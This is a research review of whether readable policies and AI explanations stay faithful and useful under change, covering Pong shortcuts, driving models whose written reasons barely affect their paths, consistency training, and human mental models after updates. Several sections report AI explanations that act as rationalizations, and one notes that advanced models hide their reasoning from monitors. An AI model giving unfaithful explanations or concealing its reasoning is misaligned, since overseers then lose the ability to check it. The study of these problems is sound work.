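The TORCS programs were readable, used few sensors and drove cautiously, so their success can't show which of these properties mattered. The evidence for simpler inputs is the strongest, because Derstroff and colleagues changed nothing else. The evidence for caution is also good, but it comes from one simulator and a few networks. None of these experiments changed only the form of the policy, so the claim that readable form itself helps a policy cope with change is unproven, though not ruled out.

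A better experiment could start with a TORCS program that finishes new tracks, and then change one property at a time:

1. **Form.** Train a neural network to copy the program, using only the sensors that the program uses. This is distillation in reverse. The network should drive almost exactly like the program on the training track. If it crashes on new tracks where the program doesn't, readable form helps.
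2. **Inputs.** Train a second network to copy the same program, but give it all 29 sensors. If it does worse on new tracks than the first network, the extra inputs are to blame.
3. **Caution.** Keep the program's structure and sensors, and tune its numbers for speed until it laps as fast as the original neural networks, or as close to that as it can get. If it now crashes on new tracks, its earlier success depended on caution. This would also test the conjecture about faster programs.

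Researchers would need to train many networks at each step and report every failure, because the results for the cautious networks varied so much. They would also need to repeat the experiment outside racing. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable set of more than 45 Atari games, rebuilt as code that researchers can edit. This allows changes that the older variants did not, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. Each game can supply pixels, a list of objects, or both. Training a network on a list of objects for 100 million steps takes less than 17 minutes on one graphics card, so training ten networks for each of 15 games would take under two days.

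If the network in the first step copes with change as well as the program does, developers could get the same robustness from a neural network with well-chosen inputs and a cautious reward. The program's remaining advantage would be that people can read, check and repair it.

A further test should measure adaptation, since a policy that fails at first may recover quickly. After the change, researchers could give the program and the networks the same amount of new experience and record how much of its old performance each policy regains. The networks would continue training, while the researchers would refit the program and, if that failed, rewrite it. Ahmed and colleagues' Flappy Bird test suggests that a program could recover well from some changes by refitting alone, but it could still recover less than the networks when the change requires a new rule.

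## Do explanations show what drove the action?

People who read a program can see what its actions depend on. Supporters of the second and third views would say that a good explanation can show this for a neural network too, but that is true only if the explanation is faithful.

While the environment stays the same, an unfaithful explanation may do little harm. Suppose a warehouse robot slows down when its camera picks up yellow tape on the floor, but the explanation it gives is that it has detected people. Tape surrounds every area where people work, so anyone who believes the explanation will predict the robot's speed correctly for months. If people then start working in an aisle without tape, the robot will pass them at full speed. The months of correct predictions could not have revealed the mistake, because there was always tape where there were people.

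### A shortcut in Pong

Something similar happened with agents that play the Atari version of Pong, in which each side uses a paddle to try to hit a ball past the other. To find out what a network relies on, researchers often use importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's choice. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made such maps for neural networks that played Pong well, and the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. A viewer would naturally think that the network followed the ball and tried to hit it past the opponent.

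The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible without changing how the opponent played. The networks failed even to reach the ball, which was still visible, and their scores fell to the level of random play.

The cause was a detail of the game that the researchers had not known about. The opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the two heights was 0.996. The networks had learned to position their own paddle based on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle was the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

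An example with invented numbers shows why this shortcut is invisible in normal play. The agent's paddle is 110 pixels from the top of the screen, and the ball is 140 pixels from the top.

| Situation | Opponent's paddle | Prediction if the agent follows the ball | Prediction if it follows the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play | 137 pixels | Down | Down |
| Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 60 pixels | Down | Up |
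| Opponent is invisible | Not shown | Down | Unclear |

*HackAtari*, by Delfosse and colleagues, tested the version in which the opponent stands still. A network's average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to +21. People who played both versions averaged −13.7 on the original and −12.2 on the altered game, so the change didn't make the game harder for them. Random play scored −20.1, so the network may also have used the ball to some extent. Networks trained from the start against the still opponent averaged 18.1, which suggests they can learn to play well without the shortcut when it doesn't work.

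The importance maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle as important. But a map shows only where the important information is, not how the network uses it. The highlighted paddle is compatible with an agent that aims past the opponent and with one that uses the opponent to locate the ball. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the only way to expose such a shortcut explicitly in an opaque network is to alter the environment. That is probably too strong, since the Sokoban researchers tested what a network relies on by changing its internal activity. But they first had to guess what to look for, and few people would have guessed that a Pong agent ignores the ball.

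### How a readable policy exposed the shortcut

Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut by reading a policy. They had trained SCoBots, agents that pass every decision through named objects and relations, and converted the last stage into a decision tree. In Pong, the tree's path to a decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and seemed largely to ignore the ball. This looked odd, so they examined how the opponent moves, then hid the opponent to check whether the agent relied on it.

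SCoBots used the same shortcut as the neural networks, and their scores also fell to the level of random play when the opponent was invisible. The readable form did not prevent the shortcut, but people could see from it which test to run, and it made the fault easy to correct. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent again. The new agent scored 17.5 in normal play, compared with 17.2 before, and it could also play against an invisible opponent. It won points with steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching. An opponent that stands still can't mislead it directly, because its decisions no longer use the opponent's position.

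A second correction left the opponent on the list but added a reward for keeping the paddle near the ball's height. Agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either. This method may be better when a cue is useful for some purposes, as the opponent's position could be for aiming.

Both corrections depend on a person noticing that a rule is suspicious. This is fairly easy in Pong, where people know that a player should watch the ball. In a warehouse, though, a rule that slows the robot near yellow tape might look sensible unless the reader asks what happens where there is no tape.

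### When written reasoning is faithful

Written reasoning is more specific than an importance map. For example, a driving model's output "a pedestrian is crossing, so I will slow down" includes both a cause and its effect. But Tang and colleagues warn that such text can be a rationalization, because a separate part of the system may have produced the action.

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves a system's decisions, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the system made them. NVIDIA found that a model drove better after training on written reasons. This is evidence that the model's reasoning is functional, but it doesn't show that the reasons the model writes while driving determine where the car goes.

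Foutter and colleagues used 200 scenes to test whether driving and explanations improve together, comparing Alpamayo models from before and after the trial-and-error stage of training. An annotator judged whether the written reasoning had changed and whether it fitted the scene. The later model often predicted the driver's path more accurately even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse, so better driving is weak evidence of better explanations.

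They also give a strict definition of faithfulness. Suppose a model writes a description of the scene $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a decision $z_3$ before it produces the path $a$ from the observation $o$. The reasoning is faithful if each step depends only on the one before it:

$$o \rightarrow z_1 \rightarrow z_2 \rightarrow z_3 \rightarrow a$$

Under this definition, if someone overwrites the decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the images call for staying in the lane. Taken literally, the definition is too strict for a real car, because the words "turn right" don't specify where the curb is and the model needs the images to plan the turn. A more practical standard is that the text determines the maneuver, while the model uses the images to work out the details. Either way, the definition suggests testing a model by changing the text, keeping everything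 else the same, and checking whether the action changes.

### What driving models know about causes

A model can't give good reasons if it can't identify which things in a scene matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 7,285 questions about 850 recorded traffic scenes. It sorts everything visible into three groups. At a junction, for example, a green light is active because the car is moving in response to it. A pedestrian beside the crosswalk is dormant because the car would have to react only if the pedestrian stepped out. A parked car at the side of the road is a distractor.

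The questions covered what was influencing the car, what would happen if something changed, and whether the car would have behaved differently if something had been different. An AI model drafted the causal diagrams the questions were based on, and human reviewers corrected 46% of them. A later audit of 365 questions found three wrong answers, an error rate of 0.8%.

Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, did best of the 13 models, answering 70.6% of the questions correctly. Four models scored below the 45.8% that random guessing would give. Alpamayo 1.5, which builds on a general-purpose model of this kind, scored only 36.9%. Chembu and colleagues attribute such losses to training rewards that tie the reasoning closely to familiar driving paths. Some of the lowest scores may instead be due to answers that their program could not parse, which it counted as wrong.

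These scores measure how well a model identifies what influenced the recorded car, not whether its explanations faithfully describe what drove its own actions. A model that wrongly treats a parked car as relevant, and slows down because of it, would lose points for correctly giving the parked car as its reason.

Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a model's score on the questions and the accuracy of its path. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether the reasoning inside any one of them affects its path.

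In another, more informative part of the benchmark, models are given a hypothetical change to the scene, such as a light turning red, and asked for a new path. One model, ORION, gave essentially the same path as before in 98.7% of cases, and two others did so in more than 80%. The best, WiseAD, changed its path in the right direction 49% of the time.

Chembu and colleagues replaced the reasoning of four models with texts that called for incompatible maneuvers. Alpamayo 1.5 produced the same path whichever text it was given, and so did OpenREAD, another driving model, whenever it had access to the images. This shows that a model can produce a path that doesn't depend on its stated reasons at all, but the test used only one scene, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

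### Changing the reasons in many scenes

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They had four driving models write their reasoning for up to 799 scenes, edited the text, and had each model produce a path from the edited version. Some edits changed the decision stated in the text. If a truck was stopped on the right, for example, the new text might tell the car to move right to avoid a truck on the left. Other edits replaced the reasoning with dots or deleted it.

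A model may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning intact. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a_{\text{original}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrased}}, a_{\text{original}})$$

Here $D$ is the average distance between two paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 meters and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 meters, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 meters.

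To judge whether such an effect is large, the researchers compared it with the effect of blanking out the model's cameras. The table shows each effect as a percentage of the blanking effect. AutoVLA appears twice because they tested it on two sets of scenes.

| Model | Text deleted | Replaced with dots | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
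| AutoVLA, first set | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, second set | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to having the text removed than to changes in its content. For these models, having some text in the usual place seems to matter, but its content has little influence. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern and reacted clearly to all three changes of content, but even its largest reaction was only 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

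Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasoning and action is weak. That is fair for AutoVLA and ORION, but for Alpamayo 1.5 it depends on how the effect is measured. The effect of rewriting the decision looks small next to that of blanking the cameras, which is about the most drastic change possible. But rewriting the decision still moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.1 meters on average, more than half the width of a typical lane. So the model's reasoning usually affects its actions more than it did in the single scene from *CausalDriveBench*.

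It is also not obvious that a car should obey an edited text. One edit replaces an instruction to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path is clear. A car that brakes anyway is behaving safely, although its text then doesn't reliably predict what it will do. Developers who make the action depend more on the text will also have to make the text more reliable, or errors in the reasoning will cause more driving errors.

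### Reasons that predict without causing

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text predicts the path. In scenes where the text gave the model's planned direction as left or right, they looked at which side the path ended on.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first set | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
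| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The direction stated by the Alpamayo models predicted the side on which the path ended no better than chance. This is surprising, because NVIDIA's check found that text and path agreed about five times in six in a smaller model that it had rewarded for agreement. The two checks measure different things, however, and the side on which a path ends is a rough measure of small movements. A car that moves left around a truck may return to its lane before the path ends, or the road may bend to the right. The result may therefore understate the text's accuracy.

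AutoVLA's stated direction predicts its path very well, yet editing its stated decision has little effect on the path. Both results would make sense if something else determined the text and the path, such as the images or the driving instruction that the model receives. Like the yellow tape, the text would then be a reliable sign only as long as its usual connection to the path holds.

The researchers also edited the camera images to remove objects that appeared as reasons in a model's text, such as a stopped truck. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new text no longer mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging because it shows that the text responds to what is in view. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one example, the text from Alpamayo 1.5 first described moving right because of a stopped truck. After the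 researchers removed the truck, the text described moving left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

Comparing the two Alpamayo models helps show the effect of an update. According to Manalu and colleagues, they have the same design, but only Alpamayo 1.5 went through the trial-and-error stage of training. In the earlier model, negating the decision had 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras, compared with 18% in Alpamayo 1.5. This update made the text matter more, but another could make it matter less without changing how the text looks. Developers therefore need to repeat these tests whenever they retrain a model.

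### Training for consistent reasoning

Foutter and colleagues tried to make reasoning more faithful by training for it. Their method uses a second model, called Pinocchio, to check five links in each answer:

1. The description fits the images.
2. The justification fits the description.
3. The decision fits the justification.
4. The path fits the decision.
5. The path fits the justification.

The fifth check is needed because a path can match the model's decision and still contradict its explanation. This can happen when the explanation gives a reason to slow down but the decision is to keep the same speed.

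For each link, Pinocchio estimates the probability $c_i$ that the two parts are consistent. The driving model's reward goes up with the accuracy of its path and with the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$\text{reward for consistency} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \log c_i$$

The logarithm penalizes a single broken link heavily. Five links with a probability of 0.9 each give a total of −0.53. If one drops to 0.1, the total falls to −2.72, so the model can't make up for a contradiction by writing a very good description.

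Foutter and colleagues trained the model on driving scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The share of answers with no inconsistency rose to 61.4%, compared with 43.4% when they trained the model only for an accurate path and 57.5% when they rewarded reasoning that resembled an expert's. The version that reached 61.4% had a path error about 4% higher than the version trained only for accuracy.

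They then tested whether consistent reasoning helps in rare situations. They used an image generator to add hazards such as a fire on the road, a vehicle in the wrong lane or a falling cyclist to 66 German scenes. In the cyclist scene, the model trained only for an accurate path wrote that it should slow down, but sped up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, but steered without braking. The model trained for consistency wrote that it would slow down and did so.

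Overall, the model trained for consistency gave an appropriate reason and a matching path in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be chance. The consistency-trained model's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, about twice as often as Alpamayo 1.5's, which is somewhat stronger evidence of an advantage. But the path of the model trained only for accuracy responded in 24.2% of scenes, so not all of that advantage comes from training for consistency.

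Another concern is that the same AI model, Gemini, labeled the examples from which Pinocchio learned, added the hazards to the images, and graded the results. Its labels agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of the examples, depending on the link, so its judgments are reasonable. But part of the improvement may come from learning what Gemini rates as consistent.

### Why consistency does not prove faithfulness

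Foutter and colleagues use a strict definition of faithful reasoning, in which each step comes only from the one before it. They show that such reasoning must pass a perfect version of the five checks, because every step will fit the previous one. An inconsistent answer is therefore a sign that something other than the stated reasoning influenced the action.

Passing the checks does not prove that the explanation drove the action, as they acknowledge. A model can choose its path directly from the images and separately write a consistent explanation. Suppose the Pong agent that followed the opponent's paddle had also written its reasons: "The ball is low on the screen. My paddle is above it. I should move down." The description fits the image, the decision follows from it, and the paddle moves down. The explanation would pass all five checks, even though the ball had nothing to do with the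 move. It would fail only when the opponent stood still and the agent's paddle went the wrong way.

Training for consistency could make this problem harder to notice, because it removes contradictions that might have made a reader suspicious, even if the stated reasons still don't influence the action. To test whether they do, researchers could edit a model's reasoning both before and after consistency training, using paraphrases as a control. If the training works as intended, changing the decision stated in the reasoning should affect the action more after training than before. Researchers could then alter cues that the text never mentions, as Delfosse and colleagues did with the opponent, to look for causes that the model leaves out.

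### Reasoning that is never written down

All tests that edit a model's reasoning require the model to write that reasoning down, and general language models need to do so less and less. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues (2026), *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. If that is right, developers may not be able to improve their models much without also strengthening this ability.

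These findings concern general language models, but many driving models and software agents are built on them. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. If a driving model produces no text, developers can still remove an object from the scene and see whether the path changes. This would show whether the object affected the path, but not what the model identified it as.

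## Can people keep up with a system that changes?

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it corrects what a person expects the system to do. People who work with a system form a mental model of it, mostly from experience. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (2018) describes drivers as using a mental model to predict what the car will do, and correcting the model by comparing each prediction with what the car does.

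A person's mental model of a system works well while the system stays the same. An update can make that model wrong, even if the system gets better on average. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will soon return to the hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it about elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes about elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts its predictions about them.

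Researchers measure how well people keep up in several ways, and the results can differ:

- Liking: whether people are comfortable with the system and satisfied with its explanations.
- Trust: how willing they are to rely on it.
- Prediction: whether they can say what it will do.
- Intervention: whether they step in when it is about to fail, and leave it alone when it isn't.

Successful intervention matters most for safety, and the other three don't guarantee it. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, so the planning researchers in the report by Baier and colleagues wanted explanations to produce an appropriate level of trust, not a high one. They also suggested a stricter test of understanding, in which people explain the system's solution to someone else.

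### An update that made teams worse

Bansal and colleagues used a game to test the effect of updates. They hired workers online to inspect boxes on an imaginary assembly line with the help of an AI called Marvin. The researchers decided at random which boxes were defective, so the workers could learn when to believe Marvin but not how to judge the boxes themselves.

In each round, a worker saw a box and Marvin's recommendation. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The worker could instead press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and its mistakes followed a pattern, such as being wrong about every blue square.

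A worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. The only way to make money was to learn the pattern. Someone who knew it perfectly would accept only the 80% of recommendations that were correct and earn an average of 3.2 cents per round.

The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% in one of three ways:

- Same pattern: Marvin became more accurate, but the pattern of its mistakes did not change.
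- Compatible update: the pattern became narrower. Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares, so it made no new kinds of mistake.
- Incompatible update: Marvin began to make mistakes about boxes that it used to get right.

Teams did better after a compatible update. After an incompatible one, they did worse than teams whose AI was not updated, even though the updated AI was more accurate. Their performance stabilized as they learned the new pattern.

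The payments help explain this result. With perfect knowledge of the new pattern, a worker would earn 3.4 cents per round instead of 3.2, or 15 cents more over the last 75 rounds. Accepting a wrong recommendation costs 16 cents, so one mistake caused by an outdated mental model cancels the benefit of the update. Bansal and colleagues set a high penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions. With a smaller penalty, the same update might well have helped.

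This experiment measured something close to successful intervention, because workers earned money by overriding Marvin at the right times.

### Measuring and reducing new errors

Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score for an update. Of the cases that the old version got right, it is the share that the new version also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

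The table shows three possible updates to a program, using ten invented cases.

| Version | Cases it gets right | Accuracy | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1 to 6 | 60% | |
| Update A | 1 to 7 | 70% | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Update B | 4 to 10 | 70% | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Update C | 2 to 10 | 90% | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Updates A and B are equally accurate, but someone who has learned to trust the program on cases 1 to 6 will be wrong about half of them after update B.

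Ordinary training does nothing to prevent such updates. Bansal and colleagues trained two types of model on 200 examples, then trained new versions on 5,000, for each of three tasks: predicting whether a convict will reoffend, a borrower will fail to repay a loan, or a patient will die in the hospital. All the new versions were better at ranking people by risk, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a simple statistical model of hospital deaths, whose new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old version had got right. A small neural network for the same task had the highest score, so the problem depends on the model as well as the task.

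Developers can reduce new errors by penalizing them in training. Normally, training minimizes a loss $L$, which is larger the more wrong the predictions are. Bansal and colleagues count the loss a second time, with a weight $\lambda$, for cases that the old version got right:

$$L_{\text{new}} = L + \lambda \times (\text{loss on cases that the old version got right})$$

In the ten-case example, suppose each error adds 1 to the loss. Without the penalty, updates A and B both have a loss of 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss stays at 3 for A but rises to 6 for B, because all three of B's errors are new. Update C has one error, which is also new, so its loss is 2 and training still selects it. With $\lambda = 3$, C's loss rises to 4, so training selects A, even though A is right in 70% of cases and C in 90%.

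The real tests showed the same trade-off. Bansal and colleagues could make updates somewhat more compatible with little loss of performance, but making them highly compatible often reduced performance a lot. How much performance is worth giving up depends on how hard it is for people to learn the new errors.

Supporters of the second view might prefer to install the most accurate version and tell people what changed. Bansal and colleagues think developers can combine the two approaches, but they doubt that explanations are enough. Updates may come too often for busy experts to retrain each time, an update may change many decisions, and it is often impossible to summarize the changes in terms people understand.

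### From advice to driving

The programs in these experiments were classifiers that gave advice, not autonomous agents. A person reviewed every recommendation before anything happened. A passenger in a driverless car, by contrast, sees only the action, may have only a second to respond, and often has no way to override it. An agent's mistakes also affect which situations it faces next.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, apply a similar idea to agents by counting the driving scenarios that a planner passed before an update and failed afterwards. They updated two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, with recordings of seven groups of traffic scenes, one group at a time, and then tested the planners in 56 simulated 20-second scenarios. To pass, a planner had to avoid causing a collision, stay on the road, drive in the right direction and make enough progress.

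The table shows the results of one training run for each method. The scores in parentheses are calculated from these counts using the compatibility formula. "Replay" means that the planner kept training on a small sample of scenes from earlier groups.

| Update method | PlanTF, which passed 32 before | Diffusion Planner, which passed 48 before |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain all weights | Lost 19, gained 4 (0.41) | Lost 14, gained 3 (0.71) |
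| Train only small added layers | Lost 12, gained 4 (0.63) | Lost 28, gained 2 (0.42) |
| Small added layers, with replay | Lost 9, gained 5 (0.72) | Lost 1, gained 2 (0.98) |

Replay helped both planners here, although its advantage depended on the order of the groups. Even with replay, neither planner was measurably better than before the updates. A developer who looked only at path error could easily have missed this for PlanTF. With replay, the average error of PlanTF's predicted path fell from 3.56 to 3.03 meters, but the planner failed nine scenarios that it used to pass and passed only five that it used to fail.

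Li and colleagues showed that updates to agents can be incompatible, but they did not study how passengers or drivers respond to them. An update that causes no new errors may also surprise people. Waymo's blackout marker may have been compatible in this sense, because a car that safely crosses a dark junction without waiting makes no mistake. But someone who stepped into the road expecting the car to wait would still be in danger. Developers of autonomous agents therefore need to count changes in behavior as well as new errors.

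### Describing a policy by how it differs

On the second view, a person who knows the old policy needs to hear only about the differences. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested a similar idea with policies for moving around a maze. Participants first memorized the policy of a player called Alice: move up in the lower half of the maze, move down in the upper half, and stay put if something is in the way. They then used decision trees to predict what another player would do from a marked square.

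Some trees were complete and gave an action at every endpoint. Others described only the differences from Alice's policy, giving an action at some endpoints and meaning "do the same as Alice" at the rest. Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large ones had nine or ten. The researchers recruited 87 people but excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice. The remaining 51 were probably better than average at this kind of task.

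| Complete tree | Tree of differences | Which was faster to use? | Correct with complete tree | Correct with tree of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete | 90% | 80% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly in any comparison. Describing the differences was never significantly better on any measure, even when it halved the size of the tree. One likely reason is that a reader who reaches "same as Alice" has the extra step of recalling Alice's rule and applying it.

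This result weakens the case for short notes about changes, but it probably doesn't apply to large policies. In the 60-rule version of the warehouse example, a description of what changes when one condition flips would be a twelfth as long as the full policy. Narayanan and colleagues expect differences to do better when compared with much longer descriptions. A warehouse worker with years of experience may also recall the old policy more easily than someone who memorized Alice's a few minutes ago.

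The result is also consistent with the Frogger study, in which clips of disagreements helped people choose the better of two agents. Choosing an agent and predicting its next move are different tasks, and an explanation can help with one but not the other.

*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared explanations of single actions. Participants read descriptions of a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. One group got a full explanation of why the system took an action, another got only the reasons it chose that action over an alternative, and a third got no explanation. After excluding careless or inconsistent answers, Winikoff analyzed 104 responses.

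The shorter explanations produced more trust than the full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. The study measured preference, trust and self-rated understanding, so it doesn't show which group could best predict what the robot would do.

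### Explanations in a moving car

People have limited attention for explanations while a system is acting in real time. Goldman, Bustin and colleagues (2025), in *The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning*, tested automatic notifications on about 800 people in an online simulation of automated driving. According to Goldman's summary in the Dagstuhl report, the notifications could give the car's next action, a comparison with an alternative, or information about the value of its choice, and the researchers tried three schedules for showing them.

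People who received notifications reported less misunderstanding than people who saw only an ordinary moving display. Trust increased significantly only in a narrower group, which included people over 60 who had used driver-assistance features and did not already distrust them. Comparing many groups is likely to produce some differences by chance, so the trust result needs repeating. The main result is more solid, but it concerns whether people felt they understood the car, and they may have felt this without being able to predict what it would do.

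Such ratings can also be misleading. *What did my car say?* (2025) reports a simulated driving study with 232 people in which errors in the car's explanations reduced passengers' comfort, satisfaction and confidence in its driving, although the car drove identically in every condition. Fluent explanations could presumably make a car that drives badly seem better than it is.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that explanations can correct a person's mental model. The researchers changed the last part of a driving network so that it scores concepts such as "close to cyclist" and chooses a path using only those scores. A dashboard showed the scores to a safety driver in a real car on private ground.

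At one spot, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the dashboard showed "approaching stopped vehicle" when no vehicle was there. The car still stopped there after the researchers removed the cone. The explanation was faithful because it gave the real cause, which was the network's mistake.

In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed the low score and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the network had not taken the cyclist into account and that a separate backup system had stopped the car. From experience alone, the driver would have concluded that the network could handle cyclists.

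Kenny and colleagues then presented these situations to 120 people online. Those who saw the car's explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first idea than those who saw generic ones (an average of 3.37 against 5.46). This is a very large effect, 1.58 times the typical spread of the answers. Part of the difference is unsurprising, since the generic explanations gave people little reason to doubt the driver. The online study also measured only whether people gave up one wrong idea, not whether they could predict what the car would do in a new situation. The driver's extra caution with the cyclist is an example of successful intervention, but it comes from one experienced driver.

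Working alongside an agent may leave even less time for explanations. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people played Overcooked, a cooperative soup-making game, with an agent that had learned its policy. The agent first picks a small task, such as fetching an onion, and then makes the moves needed for it. Some players received text or spoken messages naming the agent's current task, and others received none.

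The explanations had no significant effect on the teams' scores. Spoken explanations significantly weakened the bond players felt with the agent, perhaps because a voice made them expect a real partner. The study had only 38 people in three groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Most of the players were also used to video games.

Whether explanations help may depend a lot on the user's experience. Fernandes and Sardinha describe an earlier experiment in Minecraft by Paleja and colleagues, in which short status messages helped beginners but explanations made experts perform worse. Both groups still rated the agent more highly when it explained its decisions, so a developer who looked only at ratings would have missed the harm to experts' performance.

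### Can people check written limits?

Under the fourth view, people need to check the limits on a system's behavior, not follow its policy. Engineers often write these limits in a formal logic, which researchers often describe as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made such a claim, none of which had tested it on anyone other than the papers' own authors.

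Siu and colleagues ran the test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a simple game in which a blue team has to capture a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. They then read a set of rules and chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the rules wins, some plans that obey them lose, or no plan can obey them.

In an invented example, the rules are "stay at least two squares from every red player" and "reach the flag within 20 steps". A player who obeys both rules can win, but the rules don't guarantee it, because a player who reaches the flag and stays there also obeys them without ever bringing the flag home.

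On average, participants answered only 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who approved every set would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve, so they were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win and usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and then stopped.

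Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees did not significantly improve the scores. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard. If the program that repaired the mine pump's rules had asked the owners to approve each change, they might well have approved a dangerous rule because they could think of a case where it worked.

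Still, "never drive off the loading dock" is much simpler than the rules in this test, which had 17 to 49 symbols each, and the participants were new to the task. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs next to the rules, or asking them to choose the correct set from several. Examples may be easier to judge. In an earlier study that Siu and colleagues reanalyzed, people with training in logic did better when they only had to say whether one sequence of events obeyed a formula.

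### Following a system through several changes

A system that keeps learning also keeps changing, so people have to correct their mental models of it repeatedly. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) came closest to studying this in *Can You See How I Learn?*. They showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One robot cleaned a room without breaking vases, and the other pushed medicine across a table. After each video, participants described the robot's goals, what it knew, and how it made decisions and learned.

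People readily attribute human intentions to a learning agent. Some of the nine other people interviewed before the main study thought an agent was trying to reach an exit as safely as possible, although its rewards didn't include safety. Someone with this belief may expect the agent to become more careful as it learns, when it may only become faster. A limitation of the main study is that participants watched all the videos in one sitting, typically about an hour, and couldn't intervene.

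Replaying familiar work may help people correct their mental model of a system after an update. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes a program that imitates a particular user of coding agents. In a study with 16 users, the program reran part of one past session from each user on each of three agents. 14 of the 16 then ranked the agents differently from how they had predicted, and 12 learned that a smaller and cheaper model would have been enough. Developers could do the same with the old and new versions of one agent. However, the study doesn't show that the new rankings were more accurate, and each replay had at most three turns with a simulated user.

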